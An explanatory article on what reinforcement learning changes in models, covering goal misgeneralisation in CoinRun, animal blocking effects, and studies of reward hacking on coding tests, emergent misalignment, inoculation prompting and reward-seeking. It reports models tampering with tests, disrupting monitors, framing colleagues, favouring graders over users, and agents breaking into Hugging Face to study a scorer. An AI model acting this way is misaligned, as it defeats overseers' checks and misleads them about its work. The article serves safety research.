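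Supervised training did worse with so few parameters, reaching 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a worked example doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to absorb them all. In reinforcement learning, the effects of irrelevant details tend to cancel out over many answers. If so, reinforcement learning tends to lose whatever was peculiar to a single episode. But the cancellation isn't complete, since models can change a lot when trained on random rewards alone.

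*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about how well a model will do on new problems. The idea is that an update too small to store the answers to the training problems has to rely on something that also works elsewhere. In the simplest bound of this kind, if K bits describe the update and there are n training problems, then with 95 per cent confidence the score on new problems is lower than the training score by at most

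√((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For 208 bits and 8,523 problems, the bound is about 9 percentage points. For 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, it is far more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the new problems come from the same source as the training problems and that the base model had not already seen the training problems. The second assumption is doubtful for Qwen models.

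### How much of the model changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public models before and after reinforcement learning that was free to change every parameter. The paper defines reinforcement learning broadly, to include preference training, and counts a parameter as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent were unchanged even after thousands of updates. The parameters that did change were spread across nearly all the layers.

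Supervised training typically left only 6 to 15 per cent of parameters unchanged, but rewards don't seem to explain the difference from reinforcement learning. Supervised training on a selection of the model's own answers left 91 per cent unchanged, while preference training on text from elsewhere left less than 8 per cent unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main factor is whether the training text resembles what the model would have written, since such text requires little adjustment.

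These figures don't rule out records either. If 68.5 per cent of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model are unchanged, about 2.2 billion have changed. The researchers also repeated a preference-training run with a different random seed. About 60 per cent of the parameters that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. The location of the changes therefore depends partly on the base model and partly on the run. An investigator might be able to tell the two runs apart without being able to identify any episode from either.

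Staying close to the base model may also explain why models tend to forget less in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find the policy closest to the starting one among those that solve the new task. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two policies give to the same outputs.

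In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask why supervised training on correct answers can damage an old skill. In their mathematical model, each answer can take several forms, such as "4" or "four", and the teacher is always right but uses some forms more often than others. Supervised training teaches the policy the same preference. Because different situations share parameters, learning this preference can make the policy choose a wrong answer on an earlier task. A reward for correctness is the same for "4" and "four", so it does not push the policy towards either form.

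Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, supervised training causes errors on the old task while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof applies to a simple policy that starts with no preference between forms, such as "four" and "4", and it uses updates averaged over all possible questions and answers. In practice, a policy that happens to write "four" and earns a reward becomes more likely to write "four" than "4" next time. Averaging removes these chance effects, through which an individual episode might leave a trace. The result therefore helps to explain forgetting, but it doesn't rule out traces of individual episodes.

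### Models that describe their own tendencies

A more direct approach is to ask the model. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles, without describing it. Afterwards, the models could describe the behaviour themselves, for example by saying that they liked taking risks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) looks for the simplest conditions that produce this ability.

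A model can describe a tendency without remembering the training that produced it, just as people can know that they are left-handed without remembering how they learned to write. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data can. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. A model could make such predictions from its present tendencies alone.

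There may be an even simpler explanation for how the risk-taking models describe themselves. Training that makes risky choices more likely could also make words such as "bold" more likely in the model's self-descriptions, because both depend on shared parameters. The description would then be another effect of the training, and the model wouldn't need to examine its own tendencies to produce it.

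The amnesic patients EP and GP could usually choose the correct object from a pair, but they couldn't sort the correct objects from the incorrect ones. Betley and colleagues' models could both act on what they had learned and describe it. So a learner's ability to report a tendency is a poor guide to whether it remembers the episodes behind it.

Betley and colleagues also used supervised training, so their models learned from examples the researchers supplied and had no attempts of their own to remember. Policy-gradient training might well produce similar self-descriptions, since it also makes certain choices more likely, but their experiment doesn't test this.

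A better test of memory would ask about something that the model's present behaviour doesn't reveal. Researchers could train one copy of a model on gambles with money and another on gambles with health until both were equally willing to take risks, then ask each copy which kind it was trained on. Reliably correct answers would show that the copies retained something about the content of their training, provided they didn't also behave differently with money and health. To show that a copy had kept an episodic record, researchers would need it to identify a particular gamble, the choice it made and the result, and they would have to check all three against the training logs.

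## A game agent that ran to the wall and ignored the coin

As with Cursor's Tab model, good results on familiar tasks may not show what a policy has learned. To find out, researchers need cases where the possible explanations predict different behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created such cases by moving a coin in a simple video game.

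### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't practised. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The attempt ends when the character gets the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 steps.

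Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play from the screen image. The network was based on the IMPALA design, without the part that carries information from one frame to the next. They trained it using PPO, with a critic, for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

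They then put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. *CoinRun videos* show a similar agent dodging monsters as before until time runs out, without earning any reward.

It is harder to say how often this made the agent miss the coin, since an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it on the way. Langosco and colleagues give the miss rate only as a graph. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different scoring method and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It missed the coin in about 41 per cent of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right missed it in 44.5 per cent.

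With so many levels, chance can't explain that gap of 3.6 points, but the trained agent may just have been better at staying alive. It is fairer to compare the same agent with and without a visible coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that comparison for a different network and training algorithm, and the average reward was almost the same. Langosco and colleagues' agent did miss the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some influence on that agent.

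The agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and better still with more. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for their agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

### One reward for two cues

An update strengthens every feature that helped produce a rewarded action. In the original levels, going right and reaching the coin always happened together, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other.

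Suppose a policy can only move left or right, and has two cues. The coin cue is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The end cue is 1 because the end of the level is always to the right. Each cue is multiplied by its own weight, and the results are added to give the score for moving right. The probability of moving right depends on this score in the same way as the lever-pressing machine's probability of pressing.

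In training, both cues are always 1, so every update changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them as it was before training. If training raises the score to 4, the policy moves right 98 per cent of the time. The weights then add up to 4, but they could be 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, and the policy would earn the same reward.

When the coin is on the left, the agent's score for moving right is the end weight minus the coin weight. This difference determines what the agent does, and training with the coin on the right cannot change it.

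| Before training | Final coin weight | Final end weight | Moves right, coin on right | Moves right, coin on left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights at 0 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| Coin weight at −1, end weight at 1 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 88% |
| Both weights at 0, end cue twice as strong | 0.8 | 1.6 | 98% | 92% |

In the last row, the end cue has a value of 2 instead of 1. Each update therefore adds twice as much weight to the end cue as to the coin cue, and the policy then multiplies that weight by the cue's value. As a result, the end cue contributes four times as much to the score as the coin cue, although both predicted the reward perfectly.

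A real network shares its parameters among many features, so it has no single weight for the coin. But experiments suggest that starting values and the strength of the cues still matter. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, following colour over shape. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* reports that such preferences can differ when researchers repeat the training and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the chance events in training.

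In CoinRun, however, agents trained with different seeds all went right, so the starting weights can't be the main reason. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. Going right fits this description, because the coin is off the screen for most of a level, so many of the steps that led to the reward can't have depended on seeing the coin.

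They also found that one agent can learn two different substitutes from the same rewards. The critic gave high values to the area beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. If the policy had also learned to go to the wall, the agent should have stopped there.

The example also suggests why a few levels with the coin elsewhere can help so much. If the coin is on the left, rewarding a move to the left raises the coin weight and lowers the end weight. So the coin weight rises in every level, while the end weight rises in some and falls in others. Updates from the ordinary levels shrink as the policy masters them, but it keeps failing the unusual levels until the coin weight exceeds the end weight.

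### Overshadowing and blocking

*Reward modulation of contextual cueing* credits Pavlov with discovering overshadowing in animals. When two signals always come together before a reward, the more noticeable one may become associated with the reward, while the other becomes associated only weakly or not at all. The last row of the table shows the same effect in a policy.

The order of training also matters in blocking. *Selectivity in associative learning* describes the original experiment, in which Leon Kamin repeatedly gave rats a burst of noise followed by a shock. He then presented a light together with the noise, again followed by the shock. The rats learned little about the light, although it now predicted the shock as reliably as the noise did.

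Blocking can even lead a learner to use a faint cue instead of an obvious one. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape during a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel keeps using the shape and doesn't learn to follow the smell, even though the smell is more noticeable.

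The usual explanation is that animals learn from surprise. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of conditioning, the associative strength of every cue present changes in proportion to the gap between the actual outcome and what all the cues together predicted. Once the noise fully predicts the shock, that gap is zero, so the light gains no strength.

Something similar happens in the two-cue policy. Suppose it trains with only the end cue until it moves right 98 per cent of the time, and then the coin cue appears. With a step size of 0.5 and a reward of 1 for moving right, the coin weight at first rises by an average of 0.009 per step. In an untrained policy, it would rise by 0.125 per step, about 14 times as fast.

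The cause is different, though. The policy learns little about the coin because it already moves right almost every time, whatever the expected reward. Kamin's rats were learning to predict a shock that came regardless of what they did. PPO's critic also learns from errors in its predictions, so its insensitivity to the coin matches the animal results more closely than the policy's running does.

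*Classical Conditioning* reports signs that an animal notices the added cue and learns that it is redundant. The two-cue policy can't learn this, because it has only a small weight for the coin, and that weight would be just as small if the coin had hardly ever appeared.

Animals don't always follow the simple model either. In *The fate of redundant cues*, Jones and Pearce (2014) gave rats a blocked cue, X, and another redundant cue, Y. Food came when Y appeared with cue B but not when Y appeared with cue C, so Y added no information beyond B and C. If all cues are equally noticeable, the Rescorla–Wagner model predicts that Y will have a third of full strength and X almost none, but the rats responded more to X than to Y.

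Researchers disagree about how reliably blocking occurs. One team reported 15 failures to replicate it, which Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes partly to the choice of cues and controls. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* calls blocking robust in mice, but found that a visual cue needed prolonged training to block another cue, even when the mice already responded to it fully. If learning depended only on surprise, a cue should block others as soon as it fully predicts the food. The comparison with CoinRun therefore fits the theory of blocking better than it fits all animal behaviour.

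### Is this a wrong goal?

One could object that this is an ordinary failure under changed conditions. Learning systems often do badly on data unlike their training data, and an agent that had only ever received rewards on the right kept going right. Saying it had the wrong "goal" might make the failure sound more dramatic without explaining it any better.

Shah and colleagues agree that what they call goal misgeneralisation is one type of failure to generalise, but one in which the agent remains competent. They illustrate this with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner and kept losing points.

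A competent agent with the wrong aim can do more damage than one that has stopped working. This agent would have done better by standing still. Its input also included its rewards so far, so it wasn't trying to get reward, though other trained agents might be.

Shah and colleagues define an agent as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. The agent doesn't need to want the goal or represent it internally. They also require that the agent could do the intended task in the new conditions after a little adjustment, because otherwise the problem would be a lack of ability.

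Langosco and colleagues propose a more mathematical test to estimate whether a path more likely came from an agent pursuing some goal or from one following a fixed rule that links what it sees to what it does. In a small grid, the test put the probability of goal pursuit at 99.99 per cent for paths that led to the target's old position and at 7 per cent for mostly random wandering. But the researchers made these paths themselves, so the result doesn't show how the test would classify the CoinRun agent.

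"Going right" barely counts as a goal, since a program that cannot see the game can pursue it almost as successfully. The reply to the objection therefore rests mainly on the dodging and jumping, which the agent still did well. "It had learned to get to the right" seems a fair description of its behaviour, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the agent contained a plan. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples don't show how often it happens in practice.

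### Finding the levels that matter

If two goals earn the same reward, something other than the reward has to distinguish them. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent look at 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but gave it no rewards there.

The algorithm compared the new images with the rewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. It is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it works. Two of the five authors, Armstrong and Gorman, list the company Aligned AI as their affiliation.

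A person could then choose between the two candidate rewards, which takes one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, up from 59.1 per cent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without the person's choice, collected it in 65.4 per cent.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead changed which levels the agent trains on. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99 per cent of training levels. A policy that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so it may well stop at this one.

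Their approach uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the policy gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the policy ignores the cheese, the high-regret levels are the ones where the cheese is away from its usual place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's regret on the adversary's worst choice of levels is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its average score on any mix of those levels is within that margin of the best possible.

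They tested this in three maze games. With randomly chosen levels, agents needed about 10 per cent of levels to separate the two goals in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third, so CoinRun's 2 per cent is not a general rule. With the strongest adversary, agents pursued the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

That adversary could calculate the best possible score by solving each maze, which is rarely possible in real tasks. When the same method had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than random selection in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. High scores were hard to reach by luck in the levels that mattered, so the estimates were misleading.

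The adversary also needs a way to find or create levels that separate the goals. One version succeeded even when the original mix contained no such levels, because it could edit ordinary levels to create them. The reward in those levels also has to be right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that designers may get it wrong in rare cases. The agent would then get extra practice at the wrong thing.

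## A model that learned to cheat on coding tests

Rewards for programming tasks are easy to get wrong. The usual checker runs the model's program through tests and gives a reward if they pass. A model can pass by solving the problem, or by interfering with the tests so that they report a pass whatever the program does. A checker that uses only the test results gives both the same reward. The second is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

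In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned such shortcuts in the company's own training environments. The models then began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

Outsiders can't train Anthropic's models or use its environments, so they couldn't tell how far the result depended on either. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported reproducing the result with public models and software in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

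### How the models came to cheat

The researchers trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competition programming problems. They deliberately left three loopholes in the tests. They kept only hard problems, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5 per cent of the time, so honest attempts seldom earned the main reward.

A model can't be rewarded for a shortcut it never tries, so Golechha and colleagues first gave their models information about the loopholes, using two methods copied from Anthropic. In one, they described the loopholes in the prompt in plain English, with a request not to use them. In the other, they left the loopholes out of the prompt but used a model already trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that mentioned them.

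When asked general questions about reward hacking, models that had seen the documents named the specific loopholes 25 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for models that hadn't. But the models that had seen the documents hardly ever cheated on a programming task unless the prompt encouraged them to.

Reinforcement learning gave the model its inclination to cheat. If a model attempts a problem 16 times, failing honestly 15 times and passing once by cheating, GRPO's formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of 3.9 and each honest one an advantage of −0.26. The researchers used a variant of GRPO, so a rare shortcut on a hard problem could have a strong effect as soon as the model sampled it.

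All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, even though it also said not to use them. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The models learned to cheat soonest when the prompt asked them to. In several long runs, for reasons the researchers don't know, the reward collapsed to almost nothing and the model then learned to cheat again, more firmly than before.

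### What else changed

They then gave the models tests unrelated to the programming problems. Some were open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and others asked about the model's attitudes to its own alignment. In two more, the model could disrupt a system for monitoring it or frame a colleague. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models misbehaved. The first three rows are among the worst runs in which the prompt described the loopholes, and the others are all the runs in which the model learned to cheat from documents alone.

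| Model and how it knew of the loopholes | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
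| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The spread was real but uneven. Most of it appeared in the last two tests, and two runs of the same model could differ by 26 points. The researchers' overall score for the first Olmo 7B run on documents is 12.8 per cent, although its four results average 19.3 per cent. Each run's overall score is the sum of its four results divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers had dropped as unsuitable still count as zeros.

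They also trained models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of cheating from that of training in general. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat from documents than the version trained without loopholes. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear, because the version trained without loopholes had also drifted towards misbehaviour. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents alone raised the overall misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found with their model.

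When training heavily penalised moving away from the starting model, the models often wrote reasoning that tried to solve the problem and then cheated anyway. Without that penalty, they reasoned openly about the shortcut and misbehaved more elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model that cheats without reasoning about it has only memorised the trick, so less carries over to other situations.

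They compared only a few runs, so this result is tentative. One reader of their report deleted the reasoning from one released model's attempts and let it write only the answer. The model still cheated in all 20 attempts, as we would expect if the trick had become a reflex.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also repeated their training with a prompt saying that the shortcuts were acceptable. The model still cheated, but this spread far less to its other behaviour, even though the rewarded acts were much the same as before.

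This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it in four settings using supervised training. When the training examples contained an unwanted behaviour, the researchers changed the prompts to ask for it, for instance by requesting code that works only on the tests provided. The models then learned less of the unwanted behaviour and nearly as much of the intended skill.

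A policy with two weights shows how this could work. Its score for cheating is a general weight, which always counts, plus a permission weight, which counts only if the prompt permits cheating. The general weight starts at −4, so with an ordinary prompt the policy cheats 2 per cent of the time. Training rewards cheating until the score reaches 4, when the policy cheats 98 per cent of the time on its training prompt.

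| Training prompt | Cheats before training, same prompt | Cheats after training, same prompt | Cheats after training, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Permits cheating (permission weight starts at 4) | 50% | 98% | 12% |
| Permits cheating (permission weight starts at 6) | 88% | 98% | 5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the general weight has to rise from −4 to 4. With the permissive prompt and a permission weight of 4, the score starts at 0 and needs to rise by only 4. The two weights share that increase equally, so the general weight stops at −2. If the permission weight starts higher, as in the last row, the general weight rises even less. Similarly, Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training were also the best at preventing the model from learning it.

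This explains why a model might not cheat without permission, but MacDiarmid and colleagues measured other kinds of misbehaviour. These could change in the same way if they share parameters with cheating. When the prompt forbids a shortcut, any tendency in the model to break rules helps produce the cheating, so the reward strengthens that tendency. When the prompt allows the shortcut, ordinary obedience is enough to produce the same behaviour. Golechha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. This generalisation should be less likely when the model has permission to cheat.

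They tested the method themselves by training Olmo 7B with six different instructions, some forbidding cheating and others inviting it. The model learned to cheat under all six. They did not reproduce a clear protective effect, and describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's. These runs used a high penalty for moving away from the starting model, so there may not have been much misbehaviour to prevent.

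### A tendency behind a cue

The two-weight policy also shows a weakness of the method. After training with permission to cheat, it still cheats 98 per cent of the time when the prompt permits it. The tendency to cheat has become linked to that permission, so a test that leaves out the permission will not detect the tendency.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this in real models. They started from an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Each of the three preventive methods they examined made the models behave well on the standard questions, but the bad behaviour came back when they altered the questions to resemble the training data.

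In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers to the same questions in a format used for code, the rate was 25 per cent. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1 and 43.3 per cent.

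After training with inoculation prompting, models could misbehave again when given the training prompt, harmless prompts with a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. The models had evidently learned something about the form of the instruction as well as what it permitted.

The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training, and the misbehaviour was rarer when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably had both features. But MacDiarmid and colleagues still found misbehaviour that depended on context in an Anthropic model after further training to make it behave.

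### Honest answers that teach cheating

If the surrounding text matters this much, a model might learn to cheat from examples that contain no cheating. Azarbal and colleagues tested this in 2025. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. They prompted the model to pass every test, even if that meant writing code to fit the faulty one, and it wrote such code 28 per cent of the time.

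The researchers threw away every answer that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones. They trained one version with the original prompt and another with the sentence that encouraged cheating removed, so that the honest answers appeared to be replies to an ordinary request. Then they tested both models on new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the original prompt cheated less than before, as expected. The model trained without it cheated more, even though every answer in its training data was honest.

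The likely reason is that the examples included the model's reasoning. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned the tests, in 32 per cent it expressed an intention to pass them, and in 20 per cent it noted that one was wrong. In one example, it considered building a workaround for the faulty tests and then decided to write the correct program. Without the original prompt, the model was learning to have thoughts like this unprompted rather than in response to what the user had asked for.

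The same data raised the rate of cheating in GPT-4o. It lowered the rate in two other models that already cheated a lot, but by less than training with the original prompt did. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on hidden quirks that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own writing.

The experiment used only 146 examples of one type of task, and the researchers trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of using policy gradients. They also didn't train a model on the answers alone, which would have helped show whether the reasoning was responsible for the result. Still, the procedure has much in common with reinforcement learning on a language model, where a reward for the final answer also strengthens the reasoning before it.

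In a follow-up, Azarbal describes how to use the effect to teach a model to behave well. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on them as if they were replies to a more tolerant prompt. It should then learn to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour.

### Reasoning around a rule

What a model learned before reinforcement learning can also change how it reasons when it performs a rewarded act. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught GPT-OSS 20B five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking the rules.

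One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 updates. The models that had learned the rules reached 60 per cent by then and roughly matched the original after 120 updates.

Both kinds of model gave harmful answers, but their reasoning differed. In 92 per cent of the rule-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning included such an argument in only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as a routine maths problem.

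We would expect this from the way the training loop works. A model with a strong tendency to refuse will rarely give a harmful answer unless something in its reasoning overcomes that tendency, and the reward then strengthens that reasoning along with the answer. But the experiment doesn't show that the arguments caused the answers. Some may be excuses for answers the model would have given anyway.

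The rules didn't prevent cheating on programming tests either, but even after training that rewarded this cheating, the rule-trained models cheated less than the original model on short written tasks with an obvious loophole in the marking. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a less encouraging result by Jose and Stastny, who trained a model on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. This did not prevent the wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to cheat. To prevent it, the permission may need to be in the prompt when the model cheats.

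### Does a cheating model want the reward?

A model that tampers with its tests is not necessarily seeking reward, though an observer may well conclude that it is. Alex Turner warned against this inference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which describes a trash-collecting machine that can learn from a button press without wanting it.

Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward doesn't have to produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. Evolution selected human genes for reproduction, but people don't try to have as many children as they can. He adds that a capable agent that cared about tidying up trash would have a reason not to seize its reward button, because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead.

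Turner has since argued that reward hacking does not refute the essay, because the term covers two behaviours. In the first, a model finds an unintended way to meet a specification, such as getting the tests to report a pass. In the second, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates the reward. He thinks nearly all observed cases are of the first kind, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could alter its own reward function and did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials.

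This distinction is useful, but it makes the original claim easier to defend. Many people who worry about reward-seeking would also worry about a model that did whatever its grader approved of, even if it never changed the grader's code.

Critics also say that the argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms. Turner had restricted it to policy-gradient methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. A program built to predict the reward of each possible plan and pick the highest does aim at reward, so the essay's title is broader than its argument supports.

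The other main criticism, which also applies to policy gradients, is that training should favour a policy that works out what will earn reward. Whenever the reward doesn't match the task, such a policy earns more reward than one that simply does the task. Turner originally replied that an update can only strengthen thoughts about reward that a policy already has, and an untrained agent has none. He now accepts that this doesn't hold for language models, which have already learned about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning in pretraining. He considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

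The cheating experiments don't settle the matter, even though the model clearly earned reward without doing the task. "Do whatever makes the tests pass" and "do whatever earns the reward" lead to the same shortcut, and the reward strengthens both.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate a model's behaviour from its beliefs about the grader. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

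The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers did this with two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run meant only to improve its abilities. Neither had been through safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

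| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's beliefs about the grader must have been affecting what it did, because its behaviour didn't fit either of two other explanations. If it had acted only to finish the task, it would have broken the promise whatever it believed about the grader. If it had followed the leadership, it would have broken the promise more often in the second condition than in the first.

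The researchers also ran 14 other programming evaluations on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents only set users against developers, the results changed comparatively little during training, which makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were just more easily swayed by documents.

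Learning to cheat seems to have a similar effect. GPT-OSS 120B shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to reward hack shifted by 86.

These results are strong evidence against the view that a policy trained with reinforcement learning has no use for a concept of its grader. They don't directly test Turner's claim, because he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, and in the promise experiment the late checkpoint could please the grader by finishing the task. A transcript from the same study comes closer to testing it, because the user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one after seeing data suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration,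 so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Models have also shown interest in graders outside such experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Two of the three were staff at the evaluation group METR, and the other was a researcher at Redwood Research.

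### Evidence that would separate the views

Reading a model's reasoning won't be enough to tell whether it is seeking reward. In one transcript published by OpenAI, a model reasons about how to "maximize final reward", but it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. The model might be aiming for the number itself, or it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* considers whether late o3 was seeking reward in each episode and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

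Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. For example, a model might seek high reward now, or it might earn reward only so that its current tendencies survive training. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish these motives, because both lead a model to do what the grader rewards as long as a grader is present.

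Experiments could tell them apart by changing one belief at a time. The table lists the expected behaviour of three models that all cheat on the same programming tests.

| What the model believes | Wants the tests to pass | Wants high reward | Wants its tendencies to survive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader ignores the tests and reads the code | Still cheats | Stops cheating | Stops cheating |
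| The grader uses the tests, but nobody will use the score to train the model | Still cheats | Still cheats | Has no reason to cheat |
| It can raise the recorded score without touching the task | Has no reason to | Raises the score | Raises it if the score affects training |

The last row is closest to what Turner asks for. He has said he would count his forecast as wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The first row would be enough to answer the critics who care more about graders than signals.

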